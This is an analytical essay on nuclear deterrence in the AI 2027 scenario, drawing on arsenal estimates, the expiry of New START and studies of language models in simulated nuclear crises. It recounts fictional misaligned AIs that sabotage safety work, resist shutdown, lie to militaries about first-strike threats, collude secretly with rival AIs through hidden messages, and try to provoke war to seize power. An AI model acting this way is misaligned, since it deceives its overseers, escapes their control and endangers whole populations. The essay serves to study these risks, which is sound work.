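# Nuclear deterrence in the two endings of AI 2027

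## What is AI 2027, and what makes a nuclear deterrent work?

AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project, a small research group that forecasts AI, released it in April 2025. The story follows one American and one Chinese AI project through 2027 and then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the American project keeps using an AI that its researchers suspect of working against them, and that AI's successor eventually kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, the American project pauses, rebuilds its AI so that people can read its reasoning, and then resumes the race. A small committee of executives and officials ends up with an obedient superintelligence and power over humanity's future.

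Both countries have nuclear weapons throughout. The race ending contains an arms buildup and the slowdown ending a treaty, but nobody fires a nuclear missile in either, and AI 2027 never states what happens to the warheads. Since early in the Cold War, the standard expectation has been that a country with nuclear weapons can deter others from trying to destroy it by threatening devastating retaliation. By 2030, that expectation no longer matters in either ending, and AI 2027 doesn't explain why.

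### Who wrote it, and what kind of forecast it is

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean wrote *AI 2027* (2025). Kokotajlo, who led the work, had written a similar scenario four years earlier, and Lifland is a top competitive forecaster. According to *AI 2027*, the team started from the present, wrote what they thought would happen in the next period, and repeated this until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and began again, many times over. Their guesses drew on background research, expert interviews, trend extrapolation and tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in the roles of governments and companies.

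The race ending came out of this process and followed the team's guesses about what would happen. The team wrote the slowdown ending afterwards, as a new branch, because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Since they chose that outcome in advance, the two endings don't have quite the same standing as forecasts.

AI 2027 says of the whole scenario that "much of this is guesswork," and its warnings get stronger as the story goes on. One appendix explains why its uncertainty increases substantially beyond 2026. Two more appear at the branch point in October 2027, titled "Our uncertainty continues to increase" and "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation". The buildup, the treaty and everything that superintelligences do with weapons come after those warnings. Separate supplements work through the numbers on computing power, timelines, takeoff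 speed, security and the AIs' goals, but none covers nuclear forces.

The nuclear questions depend less on the particular year than on how many months separate the first superintelligence from the second, and on what a government can build or notice in that time.

### The story up to October 2027

The leading American AI company in the scenario is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. In mid-2026 China has about 12 percent of the world's AI-relevant compute (the chips that train and run AI systems), and DeepCent's best models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. China's leaders respond by merging the country's AI research around DeepCent and building it a giant datacenter at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Some Party members already talk about blockading or invading Taiwan, where a single manufacturer makes most American AI chips.

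OpenBrain's strategy is to use AI to do AI research. Its January 2027 model, Agent-2, triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress. In February, Chinese spies and hackers steal Agent-2's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI, and DeepCent starts working to run the model itself. The American President authorizes cyberattacks in return, but they do no serious damage because DeepCent has cut its main site off from outside networks. Both countries then shift military forces around Taiwan. These first hostile acts in the story stay small, and neither government makes a nuclear threat.

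China gains less from the theft than it hoped. OpenBrain moves on to Agent-3, which codes better than any human, and by August 2027 its AIs multiply the speed of research by 25, compared with 10 for DeepCent's. DeepCent is two months behind. China's share of world compute has fallen to 10 percent, while OpenBrain alone has 20 percent and all American companies together have 70 percent.

Two months makes little difference in ordinary arms competition, where a new submarine takes many years, but at 25 times the usual pace, two months of work equals about fifty months, or roughly four years. That conversion holds for algorithms, which an AI can write and test inside a datacenter. It may not hold for missiles, sensors and undersea drones, which have to be manufactured and tested in the physical world. Much of the plausibility of the two endings depends on how far the conversion applies to this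 hardware.

Nuclear weapons also enter the story in August. The mood among the officials who know about the project is as grim as in the worst part of the Cold War, and they begin to take seriously questions that were hypothetical a year earlier. One is "What if AI undermines nuclear deterrence?" Another is whether a six-month lead in AI might let one side use cyberattacks to leave the other blind and defenseless. The President wonders if it is safe to let AIs into military command-and-control networks, which has not yet happened with the latest models. Real practice in 2026 looks cautious on this point, though secrecy makes that hard to check. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), report that AI already contributes to many nuclear command systems. They add that it is usually assumed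 to help with maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and to stay out of targeting and launch authority.

The White House prepares for several outcomes. It could seize the datacenters of OpenBrain's domestic rivals, which would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20 to 50 percent. As a last resort, it asks the Pentagon to plan kinetic (physical rather than digital) attacks on Chinese datacenters. These attacks would mean bombing the mainland of a nuclear-armed state, and the most valuable target is at a nuclear power plant. Meanwhile, diplomats sketch an AI arms control treaty and ask whether America and China could avoid nuclear war if AI threatened to overturn deterrence. Large datacenters are hard to hide, and old nuclear treaties offer a starting point for negotiation. American officials still prefer to extend their lead. China is losing and has good reason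 to want a treaty, but its overtures fail. AI 2027's short summary lists the ways such a race can end as "war, a deal, or effective surrender".

In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human and is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It plans to build a successor loyal to itself. Researchers find circumstantial evidence that it is sabotaging their safety work, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. The government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials, and the researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Opponents reply that DeepCent is only two months behind, so the United States would lose its lead by slowing down unless it sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with kinetic strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The committee considers both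 options extreme. It votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and decides against it in the slowdown ending.

### What a deterrent has to do

A nuclear deterrent is a threat of retaliation. It works if a government considering an attack expects the retaliation to do so much damage that attacking isn't worth it. Strategists call the attack that opens a nuclear war a first strike, and the retaliation by a country already hit a second strike. A counterforce attack targets the enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities, to make the second strike small or impossible. Survivability is the likelihood that enough of the victim's forces would be left after such an attack to retaliate.

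Suppose a country has 600 warheads, close to the number China has. Even a very successful attack that destroyed 95 percent of them would leave 30, and one that destroyed 99 percent would leave six. Some of the remaining warheads would fail and interceptors might stop others, but each one that arrived could wreck a city.

The calculation gives 30 warheads, but whether that is enough to deter an attack is a political judgment. A government in a dispute over an island would presumably not accept the loss of 30 cities to win the island. A government convinced that whoever gets superintelligence first will rule everyone else might accept that loss, and by August 2027 the governments in the scenario are coming to believe something like that. China has long relied on a modest number being enough. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research organization in Washington, describes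 China's strategy as "assured retaliation," which means surviving a first strike and then responding in proportion.

Uncertainty favors the defender because the attacker has to decide based on an estimate and cannot rehearse the real attack. If planners promise to destroy 95 percent of the victim's 600 warheads but destroy only 80 percent, the victim has 120 left instead of 30.

A country that doubts its forces would survive an attack can instead launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after it detects an incoming attack but before the attack lands. All 600 warheads are then usable, including those that would not have survived. But somebody must decide within minutes, on evidence that could be a false alarm. The United States and Russia both maintain this ability and call it stabilizing. China may be moving towards it. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues,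 2026), the Federation of American Scientists' estimate of the Chinese arsenal, describes an exercise from November 2021 in which a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard drill was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch on the spot. The account did not specify whether the battalion had a nuclear role, and Kristensen, Korda and colleagues doubt that such episodes prove a formal change of posture. The Pentagon is more confident that China intends to adopt launch on warning, and cites the new silos, the exercises and the early-warning satellites, of which there are probably five.

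Crisis instability means that fear of a first strike gives a country a reason to strike first. Suppose the country with 600 warheads comes to think an attack is likely and would leave it with 30. It then has a reason to launch while it still has all 600. Its opponent can work this out, and so has a reason to strike even sooner, though neither country may want a war. Survivable forces remove this pressure, because a country that could still retaliate after an attack can wait to see whether an alarm is false. Kristensen's team makes this argument about China's buildup, which could leave China's leaders less worried about survival and therefore less likely to overreact.

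A technology that raises the 95 percent can therefore do harm well before the figure reaches 100. The dangerous period may be when the weaker side sees the figure rising and still has most of its missiles.

### What the two countries have now

The vote in the scenario takes place in October 2027, so the forces involved are close to today's. Most of the American figures below come from *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), and the Chinese figures come from the same team's table, *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). The count of American submarines comes from the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United States of America*, whose numbers date from about 2021.

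| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | about 3,700 | about 620 |
| Warheads deployed | about 1,770 | perhaps 34 |
| Long-range missiles in silos | about 400 warheads | about 343 silos, many still empty; about 220 warheads assigned |
| Long-range missiles on road-mobile launchers | none | about 132 launchers, 188 warheads |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 12 operational; about 970 warheads deployed | 6; 72 warheads |
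| Bombers | B-2 and B-52; about 300 warheads at their bases | about 20 H-6N; 20 warheads |
| Regional weapons | about 100 bombs in Europe | about 300 DF-26 launchers, 100 warheads |

The estimates for China are less reliable than the column of figures suggests. SIPRI also puts the Chinese arsenal at about 620, but Kristensen and Korda wrote SIPRI's chapter too, so its figure isn't independent confirmation. The Pentagon's 2025 report to Congress puts the stockpile in the low 600s. The federation's researchers say they can reproduce a figure that high only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new silos. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 of those silos, but the researchers have found no widespread loading in commercial satellite images.

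Forecasts of China's arsenal have been less accurate than counts of it. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency expected China to have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it expected over 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's count that year was in the low 200s. The Pentagon now projects more than 1,000 by 2030. It also used to project about 1,500 by 2035, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that this number has not appeared in its China reports since the 2022 edition. If the arsenal grows steadily from 620 warheads at the start of 2026 to 1,000 in 2030, China will have about 800 at the end of 2027, still less than a quarter of the American stockpile.

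Where a country puts its weapons matters more than how many it has. China has built 320 new silos for solid-fuel missiles in three northern fields, at Yumen, Hami and Yulin. The silos are about three kilometers apart, so an attacker has to aim at each one separately. Assigning two warheads to each silo would take 640 of the roughly 1,370 warheads that the United States deploys on ballistic missiles. If the attacker can't tell which silos are empty, it has to target those too.

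The mobile launchers are even harder to attack, since they can move and hide in tunnels across large mountain regions. The federation's researchers, who hedge nearly everything else, say plainly that no attacker, however big its arsenal, could destroy enough of the launchers to stop China from firing back. Both endings of AI 2027 depend on some way around that judgment.

China's submarines give it much less protection. They are noisy by American and Russian standards, and their missiles cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea. Satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed all six submarines in port, four at their base on Hainan Island and two at a shipyard in the north. China's bombers are a regional force.

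Most Chinese warheads are also stored apart from their missiles, under the control of the Central Military Commission, the Party's top military body. Analysts describe six stages of alert between everyday readiness and a launch order. These arrangements would be a serious weakness in a surprise attack. Kristensen's team think war is more likely to follow a long crisis, which would leave time to fit warheads to missiles. The scenario allows that time, since eight months pass between the theft of Agent-2 and the committee's vote.

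The United States relies most on its submarines, which carry more than half of its deployed warheads. It holds about 1,930 more warheads in reserve. The programs to replace its missiles and submarines are late. SIPRI reports that the Sentinel, the new land-based missile, is at least four years behind schedule and about 81 percent over its original projected cost. Because of the delay, the existing Minuteman III will serve until at least 2050. The first new Columbia-class submarine is about 17 months behind schedule. The scenario's superintelligences have to move faster than this, which is the normal speed of nuclear procurement.

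### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. Signed in 2010, it allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same. Trump ignored the offer and asked for a new treaty that includes China, which Beijing refuses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026", as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported. On the day the treaty expired, the two militaries still agreed to reopen a high-level channel that had been shut since 2021.

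The United States and Russia had not been without such limits since 1972. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026), an analysis for the Union of Concerned Scientists, estimates that each could deploy hundreds of additional weapons within weeks by drawing on its reserves, and that deployed forces could double within a few years. The loss of information may matter as much. Before Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the two sides had conducted 328 on-site inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under the treaty.

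Talks on a successor were slow to follow. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source saying there was no dialogue at all. At the end of September, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 October, Trump said he was ready to discuss denuclearization with Putin and Xi at a summit in China the following month, according to a Vietnamese report (An ninh Thủ đô, *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí*, 2026). On 16 November, the American ambassador to NATO said a treaty among all the nuclear powers was possible (RIA Novosti, *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений*, 2026).

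New START never bound China, which held its first arms control consultations only in November 2023. In the scenario, diplomats sketch an AI treaty in August 2027. They could draw on many American and Russian precedents, but on no treaty in which China had agreed to limit its arsenal.

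## How does the arms buildup in the race ending start, grow and stop?

In the race ending, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop arming. Their AIs had already made a separate agreement in 2028, which AI 2027 describes before it describes the arms buildup. The generals on both sides are therefore preparing for a war that the AIs advising them don't intend to fight.

### The AIs agree first

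By December 2027 Agent-5, the misaligned American superintelligence, is advising Cabinet officials, powerful members of Congress and military leaders. It could plausibly launch a coup, but it holds back because people could probably still shut it down. A footnote in AI 2027 adds that humans still lead in physical capabilities and in "things like access to nuclear weapons", and might use these advantages to stop Agent-5 for good or delay it for a long time. Agent-5 prioritizes reliability over speed, and the safest way for it to get the factories, robots and weapons it needs is for people to hand them over.

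Only DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, understands what is going on. It is mildly superhuman in early 2028, well behind Agent-5, and it recognizes that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do if it had the chance. The two AIs have different goals, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans.

It isn't clear what holds the two AIs to their agreement. An appendix explains how two superintelligences could bind each other by designing a joint successor to replace them, but that successor, Consensus-1, doesn't exist until 2029. Until then Agent-5 is the stronger party and could turn on its partner. The scenario's only explanation for the eventual compromise is that the AIs didn't want to fight each other. DeepCent-2 presumably has some bargaining power because it advises a government with an army, a huge manufacturing base and several hundred nuclear warheads. If so, China's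 arsenal affects the outcome, but only by improving DeepCent-2's position in a negotiation that nobody in Beijing knows about.

### Warnings, factories and a deal

Agent-5 then convinces the US military that China is using DeepCent's models to build drones, robots, interceptors and advanced hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. It also warns of an "AI-assisted nuclear first strike". Agent-5 promises to supply weapons within a few months that can resist whatever China produces. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America.

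AI 2027 never states whether these warnings are true when the AIs give them. Most become true anyway, because each military responds by building the kinds of weapons the other has been warned about. But nothing in the story suggests that anyone in either government is planning the first strike that the AIs warn of.

Senior American officers dislike letting AI systems act without a person approving each decision, but the warnings persuade them to accept it, and they speed up Agent-5's deployment across the armed forces and the defense industry. A footnote lists some of what Agent-5 might offer, including undersea drones that follow enemy submarines and small self-guided attack drones that a few spies could smuggle in and launch at datacenters and military bases from a few kilometers away. Agent-5 would also analyze the data that nearly a million people in the American intelligence community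 now work on, and take over much of the spying and counterespionage. It would help with command and control too, since it is the best strategist the United States has in every wargame.

The scenario leaves open whether any of this extends to launching nuclear weapons. In the real world, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have committed in varying terms to keeping any decision on nuclear use under human control, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI. The study also notes that AI can still shape the assessments and options that reach those humans. A President who gets every briefing from Agent-5 could therefore keep the commitment while being steered to the decision Agent-5 wanted.

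The buildup takes place in special economic zones, where the two governments waive ordinary regulation and an AI acts as central planner. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. Displaced workers come for very high pay to build factories that are generations ahead of existing ones, and Agent-5 directs every detail of their work through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million robots a month. They would double in size in about a year without any outside trade, and trade with the ordinary economy makes them grow faster. If robot output doubled in exactly a year, the zones would build roughly 17 million more robots during 2029.

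AI 2027 compares this to the way countries turned car factories into tank and aircraft factories in the Second World War, and guesses that a million superintelligences could convert factories about five times faster. It describes this estimate as very uncertain. The speed matters because the buildup has to go from a warning to a finished arsenal in little more than a year.

Most of the new capacity goes to building more capacity, and some goes to consumer goods and weapons. This is an odd priority for a country that expects a nuclear first strike. A planner that really feared an attack might choose it if war seemed at least a year away, because more factories now mean more weapons later, but the choice also fits a planner that knows no attack is coming.

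By 2029 both countries have swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers before anyone notices them, and flocks of bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones. They also have new interceptors for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and new ICBMs that are harder to intercept. The rest of the world watches in horror. After much debate, with AIs assisting, the two governments agree to end the buildup. The AIs propose the agreement's central term: both countries will replace their AIs with Consensus-1, a jointly designed system meant to want both nations to flourish. America replaces its chips in a ceremony under international monitoring, and China does much the same.

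The agreement is a real compromise between the two AIs but a sham for everyone else, because Consensus-1 inherits the distorted values of both and has no rival. A lack of physical power held Agent-5 back in December 2027. The buildup starts when people's fear is useful to the AIs and stops when the AIs no longer need it. By the time of the deal, they run the factories and much of the military on both sides.

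In 2028, the United States and China stay at peace because the AIs advising them have a deal, not because either side fears retaliation from the other's surviving missiles. The peace is only as reliable as that deal and the AIs' control over their human commanders.

### Why one trusted adviser makes an arms race worse

Political scientists call it a security dilemma when one country's efforts to protect itself make another country less safe. Interceptors can create one. Suppose a country with 600 warheads expects to have 30 left after an enemy's first strike. If the enemy builds interceptors that can stop 25 of them, only five get through. The enemy may only want protection, but it would now face much less retaliation if it struck first. The first country therefore builds more missiles, or missiles that interceptors can't stop, and the enemy takes this as a sign of hostile plans. The interceptors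 and harder-to-intercept ICBMs of 2029 are what one would expect from this process, which could have produced them without help from scheming AIs.

Better information can slow the process. A government that can see that its rival isn't preparing an attack has less reason to prepare for one itself. It helps to have several sources that can contradict each other. For example, the Pentagon and the Federation of American Scientists disagree about how many of China's new silos are loaded, and Congress can at least ask why.

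Suppose three American agencies each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly reporting that China is preparing a first strike. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together once in a thousand cases. Real agencies share sources and assumptions, so the chance would be higher. But if all three take their analysis from Agent-5, the chance of a shared honest mistake goes back up to 10 percent, and if Agent-5 is lying, their agreement is no evidence that China is preparing a strike.

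The lie is also hard to catch because the other side is hearing a matching one. An American spy in Beijing who knew nothing about Agent-5 would report that Chinese generals expect a war and are arming for it. The report would be true, and it would seem to independently confirm what Agent-5 had said.

The United States badly overestimated an enemy's missiles once before, in the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961. The Soviet Union tested the first ICBM in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. In late 1957 and 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have about 100 ICBMs roughly a year after fielding their first, and about 500 by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about how fast his factories built missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, a new National Intelligence Estimate cut the number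 to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians usually put the real number of operational launchers at about four.

The error lasted about four years. It ended partly because the agencies had never agreed, with the Air Force arguing for high numbers and the Army and Navy for low ones. The new estimate also drew on photographs from reconnaissance satellites, which had begun returning film in August 1960. The United States continued its buildup after the correction, deploying 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union later built a large force of its own.

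Neither of those corrections is likely to work in 2028. The agencies' disagreements would disappear if they all relied on Agent-5, which would also be interpreting the satellite photographs. The photographs would soon show real factories and missiles, because China in the race ending does build the weapons that Agent-5 warns about, unlike the Soviet Union of 1961, which had not built the 500 missiles that Americans feared.

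### If the agreement failed, or a commander believed the warning

If the AIs had not reached an agreement, Agent-5 would have good reason to destroy DeepCent-2 before it caught up, and DeepCent-2 could work this out. Its best defense would be the Chinese arsenal. It could urge Beijing to disperse its mobile launchers, fit warheads to missiles and perhaps launch them before they were destroyed. This is crisis instability again, but here the adviser urging these steps would understand the danger better than any human. In AI 2027, only the agreement prevents this outcome.

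War could also start even if the agreement held. The AIs warn both militaries of a first strike and promise protection within a few months, so during those months the officers believe in the threat but don't yet have the protection. If China's leaders expected an American attack, they would presumably start taking warheads out of storage, fitting them to missiles and sending launchers out of their garrisons. American satellites would photograph these preparations, so Agent-5 wouldn't need to invent any evidence. An American commander who had already been warned of an AI-assisted first strike might recommend attacking before the warheads were fitted to the missiles, and a President who took that advice would start the war both AIs wanted to avoid.

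In the scenario, Agent-5 can find out from DeepCent-2 what China's leaders believe and how frightened they are, and DeepCent-2 can find out the same about Washington. Each AI can calm its own side whenever the other reports that things have gone too far. Kennedy and Khrushchev had no such channel in the Cuban Missile Crisis. This channel makes the peace of 2028 more plausible than it first appears.

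But the AIs' control isn't complete when they give the warnings. Some people with access to Agent-5 refuse to use it, and a few of them could be military officers. Russia has a nuclear arsenal comparable to America's, and AI 2027 doesn't say who is advising Moscow while it watches the buildup. Radar can also give false alarms. A nuclear war would destroy the datacenters, power plants and chip factories that Agent-5 needs. It seems strange for an AI that cares more about reliability than speed to tell two nuclear-armed militaries that a first strike may be coming. Warnings about drones and robots might have got it the same factories at a lower risk. Perhaps only the nuclear threat was frightening enough to make officers accept taking humans out of the loop, but the scenario doesn't say so.

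### What language models have done in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have tried to test whether AI advisers without a secret agreement would steer their governments away from war by having language models make the decisions in simulated crises. In an early experiment from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented countries. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated, some fell into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

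In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate version at King's College London with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two invented powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 warheads and the other 347, a ratio close to the one between the United States and China today.

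On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The actions formed a 30-step scale, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers. Both actions took effect at the same time. If a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signaling or above, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that an accident would raise it by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

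At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out strategic attack was much rarer, happening three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule turned lesser actions by GPT-5.2 into all-out attacks the other two times. No model used any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing during the tournament. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

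One of the seven scenarios closely resembles what Agent-5 tells the Pentagon. Intelligence agencies report with high confidence that the enemy is preparing a massive nuclear strike, and the model is told that the side that strikes first will probably survive and that hesitating means annihilation. Two of the three all-out attacks happened in this scenario. In another game with the same warning, though, Claude reasoned that the two sides might be in a security dilemma, each mistaking the other's defensive preparations for preparations to attack, so it de-escalated. Claude also recognized a security dilemma in a game against itself but launched multiple nuclear strikes anyway, because it thought that backing down would invite challenges from rivals everywhere.

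The rules of the game probably explain much of the violence. The side that escalates further on a given turn gains territory, and a large enough gain ends the game with a win. A one-sided nuclear attack can therefore win before the victim has another turn to retaliate. The game counts mutual destruction only if both sides choose all-out attack on the same turn. This leaves out the threat of retaliation, which is supposed to be the main thing that stops real governments from striking first, so the high rate of nuclear use is weak evidence of how these models would behave if they expected retaliation.

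Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use with a different method. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios written by experts, with a real nuclear-armed state as the decision-maker, and asked each model to pick one of five options. The models had no score to maximize. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these were threats. Gemini chose actual use most often, in only 1.9 percent of answers.

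Those results are closer to Payne's than they look, because a game involves many decisions. An average game in his tournament lasted about 16 turns, with about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, about 45 percent of games would include it. This is only a rough comparison, because the decisions in a real crisis aren't independent and 1.9 percent is the highest rate of the eight models. But a small chance of a disastrous recommendation adds up if a government asks for advice every hour.

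The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same crisis question five times with the options in random order, all five answers matched in only 43 percent of cases. When they added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was a possible response, three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. A government that had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it was a cautious adviser.

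Payne's results are limited evidence about Agent-5. He warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. The models he tested have since been superseded, and they were far weaker than a superintelligence. Stronger models in the same games would still be playing loyal national leaders in a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, with no way to make a binding deal. But Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 have goals of their own, and both gain if neither country fires.

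The experiments are therefore more relevant to what happens if the AIs fail to agree than to the race ending as written. They don't support the idea that AI advisers are naturally peaceful, but they also don't show that a superintelligence would escalate, since it could presumably foresee a second strike even if a game's rules had left it out. The accidents are harder to dismiss, because a better strategist would have faced the same accident rule. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks happened by accident after the model had chosen something less extreme.

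### When the AIs are weaker

The AI Futures Project later published another scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), with Kokotajlo and Lifland closely involved in choosing the events. In it, two American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 resists when the government moves to shut it down. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and joins forces with the Chinese AI, later called Deep-2. Each depends on the other because neither could seize power alone. This explains more clearly than the race ending does why two colluding AIs would stay together.

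In this story, the collusion makes war more likely. Agent-4 spreads to more than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Pakistan, and stirs up hostility to the United States. The two AIs estimate their chance of taking over at only 10 percent, and much of that depends on turning humans against each other. They can't wait for better odds because Elara-3, an American AI on humanity's side, will soon overtake them, so they try to push the world into war. In December 2027 an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's datacenter in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response.

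Agent-5 doesn't take such a gamble, because it expects to win if it waits. Peace in the race ending therefore depends on the AIs' confidence as well as their agreement. If the two AIs had expected a third to overtake them, they might have used their warnings to start a war.

American leaders are tempted to ignore the nuclear threats. Elara-3 argues that this would normally be reasonable, but that Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind many of the threats and don't fear retaliation as humans do. Both AIs expect the United States to make them irrelevant eventually, and they think a chance to control the world, and later whole galaxies, is worth risking destruction. Deterrence works poorly on a government whose adviser thinks this way. However, according to a footnote in the scenario, neither AI has compromised any country's nuclear command systems, so they would have to persuade people to launch.

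The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and goes no further. Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably can't provoke a large enough war, and they contact Elara-3 to negotiate. The three AIs agree to divide the universe beyond Earth, with half going to Deep-2, a quarter to Agent-4, and a quarter to Elara-3 on behalf of the United States and its allies. They design a Consensus-1 to enforce the bargain along with a public arms control treaty. Elara-3 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their own governments only about the treaty. The American government knows what it is signing because Elara-3 is an honest adviser, which neither government has in the race ending.

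Kokotajlo finds the sequence a bit too fast and optimistic, though similar things happen quite often in the team's tabletop exercises. He writes that there might really have been a third world war. The scenario's main author thinks it is plausible that the deal would collapse, and that the AIs would then attempt a takeover and a world war would follow. He chose the version in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to model.

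## What does the treaty in the slowdown ending settle, and what does it leave out?

In the slowdown ending, two superintelligences again agree to build Consensus-1, a single AI that will enforce peace on Earth. They agree in July 2028, a year earlier than in the race ending, and this time one of them obeys a committee of Americans. Their agreement also divides the resources of space. AI 2027 describes no terms about nuclear weapons.

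### How the United States loses its lead and regains it

After the Oversight Committee decides to slow down, researchers cut off the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. They question isolated copies, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut Agent-4 down. In November 2027 they replace it with Safer-1, which has to reason in English that people can read. Safer-1 makes research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. By December the American and Chinese AIs are about equally capable.

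The United States still has far more chips than China. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain then has half of the world's compute, about five times China's share. AIs now do all the research in both countries, so brilliant Chinese researchers can no longer make up for having fewer chips.

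China wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if it can't get that. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. Engineers in both countries have already worked on devices to enforce such a deal. But neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither believes these devices could guarantee the other's honesty, so they agree on nothing. The United States tightens its export controls and requires all chips to carry tamper-resistant hardware that can report their location, among other things. An even-handed treaty was probably easiest to reach that December, while the two countries' AIs were equal.

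By February 2028, Safer-3 speeds up research by a factor of 200, compared with 150 for its Chinese rival. American cyberattacks slow China's progress by 40 percent. Safer-3 lists a compromise with China among the President's options, but he chooses to race. Safer-4, a superintelligence, follows in April. Both countries open special economic zones, where factories soon build drones, missiles and industrial robots. In May, the American robot army is still much smaller than human armies, though far more advanced.

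At a summit in June, some American delegates wear earpieces connected to Safer-4, and the Chinese delegates have laptops connected to DeepCent-2. Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be loyal. The Chinese refuse to hand over DeepCent-2's weights but agree to run tests that Safer-4 has designed, on their own datacenters and with older models in charge. DeepCent-2 passes, but the Americans ask how long it has been running security at those datacenters, and the talks make no further progress. Any Chinese inspection of DeepCent-2 is just as hard to trust, because the inspectors depend on computers that DeepCent-2 guards.

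### A secret offer and a decoy

In July DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 without the knowledge of China's leaders. According to a footnote, it might do this by planting deniable euphemisms in public documents for Safer-4 to decode. DeepCent-2 admits that it does not care about China. It wants to spend the rest of time accumulating power, compute and certain kinds of information, and it sees the Chinese population as an annoying obstacle. Safer-4 replies that its own training succeeded and that it will one day help Americans and their allies settle the universe.

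Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 settle the terms quickly. Safer-4 gets property rights to most of the resources in space, because it and the United States are stronger, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 will let Safer-4 do almost anything on Earth, and for an extra few percent of space it would even let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet.

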